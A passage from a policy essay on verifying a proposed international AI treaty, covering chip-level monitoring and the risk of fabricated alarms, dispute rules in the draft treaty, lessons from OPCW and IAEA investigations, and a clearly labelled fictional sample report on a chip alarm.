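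That argument does not count against a publicly known attestation feature, but it is stronger against remote shutdown, because anyone who stole or misused the controls could disable a country's AI industry. The draft treaty lists remote deactivation as a possible tool, to be used only if the United States and China both agree. A treaty might therefore ask China to accept in its data centres roughly the functions that its regulator had treated as a threat. The requirement for joint agreement would not reassure a government that feared a hidden shutdown mechanism.

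Aarne and Petrie suggest that experts from rival states could build trust in the design by reviewing an existing one or creating a new one together, with a justification for every choice. They take the fear of sabotage seriously, citing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. If joint work proved impossible, each side could supply its own monitoring processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A country could then trust the result without trusting the other side's processor. However, a mismatch would not show which processor was wrong, and either side might be able to halt the other's chips by making its own processor fail.

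Under the proposal, inspectors would also examine one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, there would be a 63 per cent chance that the sample included at least one of them. But this check only catches chips that differ from the approved design, so it would miss a flaw in the design itself.

### Two officials and one alarm

Trust in the hardware can matter more than the quality of the sensor. Suppose an alarm catches 90 per cent of violations and sounds by accident in 2 per cent of compliant cases. It sounds at a data centre in China, and two foreign officials have to decide whether to believe it.

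Before the alarm, an American official put the chance of a violation at 20 per cent, and the official puts the chance that somebody would fabricate an alarm at 0.1 per cent. In 10,000 cases like this one, the alarm would sound in about 1,800 of the 2,000 violations and about 168 of the 8,000 compliant cases. The official should now be about 91 per cent sure of a violation.

The table's wary official, from a country friendly to China, starts out thinking a violation is 2 per cent likely, and sees a 10 per cent chance that whoever controls the hardware would make the alarm sound whatever the data centre was doing. Out of 10,000 cases, 200 would be violations, and 182 of those would bring an alarm. So would 1,156 of the 9,800 compliant cases, mostly through fabrication. After an alarm, this official should therefore be only about 14 per cent sure that a violation had occurred.

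In general, let *s* be the initial suspicion, *d* the share of violations that the alarm catches, *a* the rate of accidental alarms and *f* the chance of fabrication, assumed to be the same whether or not the state is cheating. The chance of hearing an alarm is *v* = 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) if there is a violation and *c* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*) if there is not. The probability of a violation after an alarm is

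*sv* / [*sv* + (1 − *s*)*c*]

| Who hears the alarm | Initial suspicion | Accidental alarms | Feared fabrication | Belief after the alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American official | 20% | 2% | 0.1% | 91% |
| Wary official | 2% | 2% | 10% | 14% |
| Wary official, better sensor | 2% | 0.1% | 10% | 16% |
| Wary official, trusted hardware | 2% | 2% | 0.1% | 47% |
| Wary official, both improvements | 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 90% |

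A better sensor that cut accidental alarms twentyfold would barely affect the wary official, who thinks that most alarms are fabricated rather than accidental. Convincing the same official that fabrication is very unlikely would raise the figure to 47 per cent. The better sensor becomes valuable only after that, because accidents are then the main innocent explanation.

Neither official has made a mistake in reasoning. The American could fairly call the other's answer a dismissal only if the 10 per cent had no basis. After the H20 dispute, an official might reasonably think that 0.1 per cent was too low. The example's weak point is that nobody knows how to measure the chance of fabrication, so a government that wants to ignore an alarm can choose a high figure and defend it for years.

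The same arithmetic shows when additional evidence helps. Suppose a second, equally good sensor also sounds an alarm. If the party that the wary official suspects of fabrication controls both sensors, the official's estimate stays at about 14 per cent, because that party could have faked both signals. If different parties control them, so that each signal would have to be faked separately, the estimate should rise to about 55 per cent. A power meter built by one rival and a network device built by the other would therefore provide stronger evidence than two excellent sensors from the same supplier.

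### Settling disputes under the draft agreement

The draft treaty creates a technical body and a political organ, the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. Under Article XI, any state may raise a concern with a state it suspects, and must tell the Council and the head of the technical body. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer is not good enough, the accuser can ask the Council for help. The Council can ask the technical body for more documents, hold closed technical sessions or order a short-notice inspection, for which the accused must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, take away AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the stronger measures in Article XII.

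Starting with a question is sensible because many alarms would have ordinary explanations. But the Council decides by consensus, and neither Article XI nor the rules on voting exclude a member accused of cheating, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Each can also veto the technical body's decisions, apparently including an order to switch off its own suspicious chips. By contrast, the OPCW's Executive Council can decide by a two-thirds majority, and an accused state would have no veto over an inspection under the nuclear test ban.

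Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the technical body give both powers all its information, unfiltered, and letting each run its own verification. The United States could then reach a conclusion without China's consent. But other countries might hear opposite conclusions from the only two states with all the data.

### Protective actions

Under Article XII, a state may take "necessary and proportionate" action if there is "credible evidence" that somebody is building superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. This can include sabotaging computers, seizing chips or attacking AI hardware with military force, even if the target has not signed the treaty.

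Article XII includes safeguards against misuse. Force is a last resort, normally after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state may not use the article as a pretext for taking territory, changing a government, extracting resources or pursuing wider military aims. It must publish a statement of what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop, and it must stop once those conditions are met. The Council then reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly aimed, and can penalise a state that abused the article. Other states can also complain of misuse under Article XI.

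These safeguards leave the most important judgement, whether the evidence is credible, to the state that wants to act. Article XII does not require a finding by the technical body, and the state's public statement does not have to include evidence. The state may skip sanctions in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and a government could describe almost any alarm about a fast computation that way. If the United States or China carried out the attack, it would also sit on the Council that reviews it and could apparently block a ruling against itself.

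The article also bars states from retaliating against protective actions that meet its conditions. But a government under attack would have to decide whether to retaliate long before anyone ruled on whether the action met those conditions, and it seems very unlikely that it would wait for the review.

The ban on pretexts does not mention the most likely ulterior motive in AI, which is to damage a competitor's computing industry. The article limits action to preventing superintelligence, so an attack for commercial advantage would violate it. But a state with that motive would hit the same chips and power supplies as one that sincerely feared superintelligence, so its choice of targets would not reveal its motive.

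Scher and colleagues answer that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They argue that explicit rules deter cheating better than silence and make it possible to set limits. That is a fair point, because without Article XII a frightened government could still bomb a data centre and would not have to explain itself publicly. Their precedents include the 1998 bombing of Iraq and Israel's 2025 strikes on Iran, and inspectors lost access after both. An attack on a data centre could also destroy the chips and records that might have shown whether the alarm was right.

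### Whether hardware evidence would be harder to politicise

A hardware alarm applies the same test to every data centre, and governments would have agreed on the test before they knew whose data centres would trigger the alarm. Nobody changes "possible" to "likely" just before publication. A government can pressure an inspector or remove the head of an agency, as the United States did with Bustani, but those tactics don't work on a power meter. Continuous monitoring also removes the complaint that inspectors came only when a rival wanted an excuse.

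Signed records would avoid some of the custody disputes that weakened the samples from Syria as evidence. In Sokolov's experiment, nobody could attach a false outcome to a genuine report without the check failing. Because automatic equipment can release very little information, a state would also have less reason to fear that inspectors were spying for its enemies, which has been one of the best arguments for keeping them out.

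An AI hardware alarm could be disputed on the grounds that people still make the judgements, only earlier and with fewer witnesses. Somebody chooses the limits, approves the software fingerprints and decides how many missing chip-hours will trigger an alarm. Sokolov concedes that attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it", because the checker has to trust the chip's maker and whoever manages the keys.

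People would also have to decide which alarms to pursue. If 500 data centres all obeyed the treaty and each had a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm every month, there would be about 120 false alarms a year. The draft allows at most 20 short-notice inspections a year in any one country. Choosing among the alarms would give governments many chances to show favouritism, even if every sensor was unbiased.

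Unlike an inspector, a chip cannot explain a conclusion, answer questions or admit to being unsure. Very few people could judge a claim that the chip contained a hidden back door, and no amount of testing would completely disprove such a claim. An inspector's error usually affects one case, but a serious weakness in a widely used chip would cast doubt on every report that such chips had signed.

Hardware evidence would therefore probably be harder to distort in a particular case but easier to reject altogether. Much depends on who built the equipment. If one rival designed it and the other only agreed to its use, the accused could raise the H20 objection on the first day of a crisis, and many governments would find it plausible. The objection would be weaker if both had built parts of the system and had watched it catch violations planted as a test, much as the OPCW tests laboratories with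 control samples. Both would have to do this before the first serious alarm, while neither knew whose data centre would set it off.

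## Reporting and review rules that protect a finding

Planted tests make a monitoring system more accurate, but they will not persuade a government that distrusts whoever planted them. A technical body is credible if its methods would usually catch a mistake, but governments may believe or disbelieve its findings for other reasons. The IAEA was credible in March 2003 when it reported that Iraq's aluminium tubes were probably for rockets, but the United States did not believe it. American analysts believed Curveball's reports for years, although nobody had established that he was credible.

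Some rules mainly prevent errors, and others mainly help outsiders check for them. The OPCW's laboratory system is very good at preventing errors, but in 2018 Russia used one of the system's safeguards as material for an accusation.

### From sample to laboratory report

Inspectors divide a sample into eight portions, according to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*. They give one to the inspected state, use two for on-site tests and keep five in case outside laboratories need them. The inspected state can therefore check the result against its own analysis of the same material.

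If the Director-General decides on outside analysis, at least two laboratories have to do it. The OPCW split its Douma samples for this purpose at its own laboratory in Rijswijk, the Netherlands. Slides by Atas show that staff give samples new codes before sending them out and include two kinds of test sample. A control contains a chemical that staff have added, and a blank should contain nothing of interest. A laboratory that cannot tell which sample is which has to treat them all alike.

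The test samples help the OPCW judge how far to trust the main result.

| Planted chemical in the control | Blank | Sample from the site | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found | Clean | Suspect chemical found | The chemical was in the sample |
| Found | Clean | Nothing found | The chemical was absent or too dilute to detect |
| Missed | Clean | Nothing found | The laboratory may have missed something here too |
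| Found | Contains the suspect chemical | Suspect chemical found | The chemical may have come from the laboratory |

Only designated laboratories may analyse real samples. In April 2023, 26 laboratories in 21 countries were designated for environmental samples. A laboratory must be accredited, have taken part in at least three of the last five official proficiency tests, and have passed its last three in a row, according to the OPCW (2023). In each test, the organisers add several chemicals to a solid or liquid at 1 to 50 parts per million, often with diesel fuel or something similar to hide them. *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals* explains that a laboratory must confirm each chemical by at least two techniques, and that a single wrong identification means failure. A laboratory that fails can lose its designation. This strictness is reasonable because a false report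 of a nerve agent could help start a war.

Using two laboratories greatly reduces the risk of a false positive. If each wrongly found a nerve agent in one sample out of 100, and their mistakes were independent, both would do so in only one out of 10,000. But the system cannot show whether someone tampered with a sample before the OPCW received it. If somebody had poured sarin onto the soil beforehand, both laboratories would correctly report sarin. The system therefore did little to settle the arguments over samples that rescue workers had collected in Syria.

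### The BZ dispute

In the Salisbury case, two designated laboratories confirmed that the victims had been exposed to a toxic chemical and two others found it in environmental samples, according to The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact*. On 12 April 2018 the OPCW published a summary confirming Britain's identification of the poison. Two days later Sergei Lavrov read from what he described as the report of a Swiss laboratory at Spiez. He said that the laboratory had found BZ and its precursor, a chemical used to make it, and that the victims' symptoms fitted BZ better, according to TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts' conclusions on Salisbury case omitted*. But he also said that the laboratory had identified A-234, a nerve agent of the Novichok type that Britain had named.

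On 18 April, OPCW Director-General Ahmet Üzümcü answered in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) that the precursor, known as 3Q, came from a control sample the OPCW's own laboratory had prepared. Two laboratories had reported finding it, as they were supposed to.

The better the OPCW disguises a control sample, the more alarming a leaked page of the laboratory's report will look. A laboratory that does not know which sample is the control has to report the planted chemical as if it were a real discovery. A realistic control also has to contain something weapons inspectors look for, so its contents will usually sound sinister.

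Secrecy made the claim harder to refute. The Spiez laboratory's contract barred it from confirming or denying that it had taken part. Üzümcü would not release the full laboratory reports, because they could reveal which laboratories had done the work. Outsiders therefore had no original to compare with the passage Lavrov claimed to be quoting. The Swiss delegation said that its laboratory would not have written that passage, and McLeish, in *The Skripal case*, also doubts that the quotation was genuine.

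Russia rejected the explanation. Viktor Kholstov, who headed a Russian government centre on chemical and biological weapons treaties, told reporters that the OPCW had confirmed that BZ was "indeed present in the samples". Üzümcü's published remarks mention only the precursor, and only in the control sample. According to Interfax's *Russia to keep working with OPCW to clarify presence of BZ agent*, Kholstov also asked why the OPCW had needed to test laboratories it had already certified. Certification reflects past tests, so a control is still needed to check whether a laboratory analysed a particular batch correctly.

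To let outsiders check whether it had invented the control after Lavrov spoke, the OPCW could have given several governments a sealed, dated description of every control before sending out the samples. The governments would have opened it once the laboratories had reported. The laboratories would still have worked blind, and Russia could have compared the description with the page that Lavrov read.

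### A standard of proof fixed in advance

A technical body can announce before an investigation how much evidence it will require for each conclusion, which makes it harder to demand more proof when the answer is inconvenient. For example, before a Vela satellite detected a double flash in September 1979, the American government could have used the 41 earlier double flashes to decide how far the satellite's two sensors could disagree before it would discount a signal. The White House panel might still have doubted that the September flash was a nuclear test, but critics would have had less reason to suspect that the panel had chosen its standard to suit President Carter.

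An agreed definition of non-compliance might also have made the IAEA Board's 2025 finding on Iran harder to mistake for proof of a bomb programme. Alvira presumes that governments left the term undefined so that they could handle unusual cases. That is a serious objection to a fixed standard, because its drafters cannot foresee every case. Cheats can also use a published limit to work out how much they can do without being found non-compliant.

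Governments may also be unable to agree on a standard. The Security Council could have defined in 2002 how much cooperation from Iraq would be enough, but the vagueness of resolution 1441 had helped it win the votes of all fifteen members. In the Douma case, a standard already existed, and the dispute was over whether the evidence met it.

### Publishing methods and confidence

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a report on an alleged attack to describe the stages of the investigation, including where and when inspectors took samples (Acts Online, *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*). An outside expert who wants to check the conclusions also needs details such as the concentrations, the control results and any computer models.

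Laboratories can sometimes publish a great deal of data. *Fatal sarin poisoning in Syria 2013* presents results from a Dutch and a German laboratory that tested many tissues from one victim. The laboratories used several methods and their results matched, so another chemist can judge the evidence without trusting either laboratory.

Publication would probably have helped most at Douma, where the OPCW never released the engineering studies that contradicted Henderson's assessment. Critics of the FFM complained in *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* that the mission had merged all witness testimony into one account without analysing the discrepancies. An anonymised list of what each witness reported would have shown whether the discrepancies mattered.

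Inspectors should also state their confidence in each conclusion separately. The IIT had strong evidence that chlorine was present at Douma but only a plausible theory of how one cylinder had landed on a bed, and it stated both as findings. Separate confidence levels would have let it concede that the theory was weak without casting doubt on the presence of chlorine.

The main objection is the need for secrecy. Publishing details can endanger witnesses, and a full description of an instrument shows cheats what it will miss. Removing names is not always enough. If the Swiss could tell from the wording that a passage was not their laboratory's, others might be able to tell which laboratory wrote a report. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2018), Russia complained that the Salisbury summary did not explain how a supposedly unstable chemical could still be highly concentrated almost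 three weeks later. A full answer might have required details about the nerve agent that the OPCW had good reason to keep from terrorists.

Publishing a result also does not force anyone to accept it. Seismologists had open data on the 1997 tremor near Novaya Zemlya, but American officials still took more than two months to withdraw their suspicion that it was a nuclear test.

### A recorded channel for dissent

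The Convention already allows "differing observations made by inspectors" to be "attached to the report" after an ordinary inspection. The panel that heard Whelan's complaints in 2019 used almost the same words when it asked for a forum in which inspectors could "report their differing observations", as quoted in Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria*. But the Convention's rule is optional, the reports are confidential, and the FFM worked under a separate agreement with Syria.

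A stronger rule would let any member of the team, or any expert it had consulted, submit a signed objection before publication. A senior scientist from outside the team would have to answer in writing by a set date, and the inspection body would publish both texts without names. The toxicologists' doubts about Douma would then have appeared in March 2019, next to the OPCW's reasons for preferring the experts it consulted later. Henderson and Whelan might still have gone to the press, but nobody could fairly have said that the OPCW had hidden their objections.

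Requiring agencies to record disagreement would not have helped in Washington in 2002. The American agencies did record their disagreement over the aluminium tubes, but officials who cited the tubes in public played it down.

Publishing dissent can also create a false balance. A reader who sees one objection beside one conclusion may think the experts are evenly divided, even if twenty of them support the conclusion. The inspection body should therefore report how many people share the objection and what evidence they had seen. If they missed something important, the body should show it to them and ask whether they have changed their minds. The OPCW called its two dissenters "uninformed" without doing so.

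### Review by experts from rival states

Russia has twice asked to work alongside investigators of poisonings that other governments blamed on it. In April 2018 it proposed a joint inquiry with Britain into the Salisbury attack, and said it would accept the results of an investigation only if Russian participation was mandatory. McLeish reports that Canada called the proposal a "time-wasting attempt at legal obfuscation". Only six members of the OPCW's Executive Council voted for it. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020, Russia wanted its experts and the OPCW's to analyse samples taken from him in Omsk, Russia, and compare the results with the OPCW's own. In a statement published by the OPCW (2022), Russia complained that the Secretariat "did not rise to the occasion".

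Russia's request to compare samples was reasonable in principle, but requiring its participation would have let it stop the Salisbury inquiry by walking out. A review can avoid this problem if it starts after the investigators have finished. Experts chosen by the accuser, the accused and several uninvolved countries would examine the full record in a secure room. They would have a few weeks to list where they agreed and disagreed, and none of them could block publication.

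The OPCW already has a similar body for disputes about leaked secrets. Its Confidentiality Commission has 20 members, four from each of five regional groups, who serve as individuals rather than for their governments. It must offer mediation within 21 days of receiving the defence and report within 30 days of the end of its hearing, according to the OPCW's *Amendments to the Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2022).

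At Douma, reviewers might have narrowed the argument about the cylinder on the terrace by agreeing on what a fall from each height would do to the roof, while leaving open whether a helicopter had flown low enough. They could not have prevented Israel's 2025 attack on Iran, which Israel had planned before the IAEA delivered its assessment.

Experts from an accused state may obstruct the review on their government's orders or use the record to identify witnesses. The risk is real, as Russian intelligence agents showed when they tried to break into the OPCW's network in 2018. Other governments distrust foreign experts too. The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on condition that no sample taken in the United States could leave the country for analysis.

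### A right of reply with a deadline

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one state can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another. The inspected state must receive a draft of the report within 20 days of the inspection and may propose changes, which the Secretariat can accept or refuse. The final version is due within 30 days, so the state cannot delay it indefinitely.

Syria and Russia commented on the FFM's Douma report only after publication, and the OPCW (2019) answered them in May. If Syria had seen a draft, it could have raised the similar holes in neighbouring roofs in time for the FFM to discuss them in the report. Iran might have gained more from a formal chance to reply to a draft in 2025, when it complained that the IAEA had never given it the information linking uranium particles at two of its sites. The agency would then have had an occasion to hand over the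 information or explain why it could not.

In another case, Assad's government gave the IIT no concrete information about Kafr Zeita, and a few more weeks to respond would hardly have changed that. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France attacked Syria before there was any report for Syria to answer.

Giving an accused government time to reply could also let it clean up a site, threaten witnesses or attack the report before anyone else has read it. If the state has not replied by the deadline, the body should publish the report and record that there was no reply. Baker and colleagues mention that governments could either presume that a state refusing to cooperate is hiding a violation or make the refusal a violation in itself. The second option is safer, because a state may have other reasons to keep inspectors out, as Iran did after it was bombed in 2025.

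### A sample report on a chip alarm

The sample below applies these rules to the earlier example of a data centre with 720,000 chip-hours unaccounted for. The site, measurements and replies are fictional, but the limit of 10²⁴ calculations comes from the draft treaty.

> **ILLUSTRATIVE SAMPLE – NOT A REAL REPORT. Site 14, missing chip reports, 4–7 March. Issued 28 March; replaces the preliminary report of 9 March.** **Conclusion.** There are reasonable grounds to believe that 8,000 chips were working for 90 hours without sending valid reports, but not that they carried out a forbidden training run. **What the devices recorded.** The chips sent no valid reports from 02:00 on 4 March to 20:00 on 7 March. The checker marked them all "expired" and none "contested". Power meters showed them drawing 80 to 85 per cent of full power throughout. The device that monitors traffic between the chips recorded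 nothing, because the operator had disconnected it for maintenance announced on 20 February. **Tests of the system.** Over the past year, the technical body planted 40 gaps at monitored sites, and the system detected 37. The sealed list of planted gaps, opened on 9 March before observers from both powers, did not include this one. **What is inferred.** The chips were computing (*high confidence*), because idle chips would have used much less power. They ran at 35 to 40 per cent of their rated speed (*moderate confidence*). At 40 per cent they could have done about 1.03 × 10²⁴ calculations, just over the limit for a training run. At 35 per cent they could have done 0.90 × 10²⁴, which is under it. **What is unknown.** The technical body does not know what the chips computed, for whom, or whether the maintenance was related to the missing reports. **The state's reply.** The reply arrived on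 12 March, within the five days allowed. The state blames a faulty software update and says that a customer was modelling the weather. It has offered the customer's records. **Dissent.** One of seven analysts thinks that regular dips in power point to AI training. The other six answer that weather models also pause regularly to save their results. **Outside review.** Experts from both powers and three other countries agree on the number of missing hours but not on the chips' speed. **What would change the conclusion.** The technical body will repeat random parts of the weather work on computers that both powers trust. If the results match and the work accounts for most of the missing hours, it will withdraw the alarm. If they do not match, or the customer does not exist, it will reconsider whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that a forbidden run took place.

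The report's conclusion states the accusation and its limit in one sentence, so a government can't quote only one of them without cutting the sentence. The report leaves it to the Executive Council to decide on compliance.

A determined critic could still dispute the finding. An American official could point out that the traffic monitor was disconnected when the chips stopped reporting. A Chinese official could reply that a forbidden run at 35 per cent of rated speed would not have fitted into the gap. But the customer's records and the repeated calculations could help settle the facts they were arguing about.

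The sealed list of planted gaps addresses the problem the OPCW faced over BZ. If someone leaked a planted gap as proof of cheating, the technical body could show that it had written the test down beforehand. But governments would have to keep the list from the operators, because an operator who knew which gaps were planted could hide a real one among them.

Speed is the hardest part, because governments that feared a dangerous AI system would not wait three weeks for the outside review. The technical body could publish the recorded measurements and the list of unknowns within a day, since neither requires much interpretation, and add the rest as it arrived. But most people would read this preliminary report rather than the full one, and it would list the missing hours and the high power readings without the state's explanation.
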